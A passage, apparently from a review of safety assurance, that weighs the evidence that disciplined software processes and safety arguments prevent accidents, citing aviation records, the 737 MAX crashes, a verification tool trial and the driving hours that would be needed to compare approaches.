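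The best evidence for disciplined assurance comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the main aviation software standard but failed to meet its requirements. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote.

But this record leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Airlines also have trained pilots, back-up systems and thorough accident investigations, so we cannot tell from the record how much of their safety comes from the software process. The record is even weaker evidence about learned components, which lack detailed requirements.

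Controlled comparisons are rare and usually measure something other than accidents. Daniels and Tudor describe a trial in which people looked for 48 deliberate errors in car software designs. Manual review and two software tools all found the 48 errors, but the formal verification tool, made by Tudor's company, was 60 to 80 per cent faster and found one more error. The trial supports a claim about time and cost, but all three methods might have prevented the same accidents.

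In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found "little hard evidence" that the practices recommended in standards such as IEC 61508 improve the chances of success. The newer proposals have not supplied that evidence. Burton and colleagues say only that their combined measures may partly reduce the shortcomings in assurance.

Accident rates alone would take a long time to show whether one kind of safety argument prevents more accidents than another. Suppose vehicles with ordinary documentation have one serious accident per million hours, and a better kind of safety argument halves that rate. Researchers would need roughly 50 million hours of driving with each approach to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could learn sooner by checking individual claims in safety arguments against what happens in service, for example by counting how often a truck meets a condition its makers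 had ruled out. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected such records even for mathematical proofs, so nobody knew how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.
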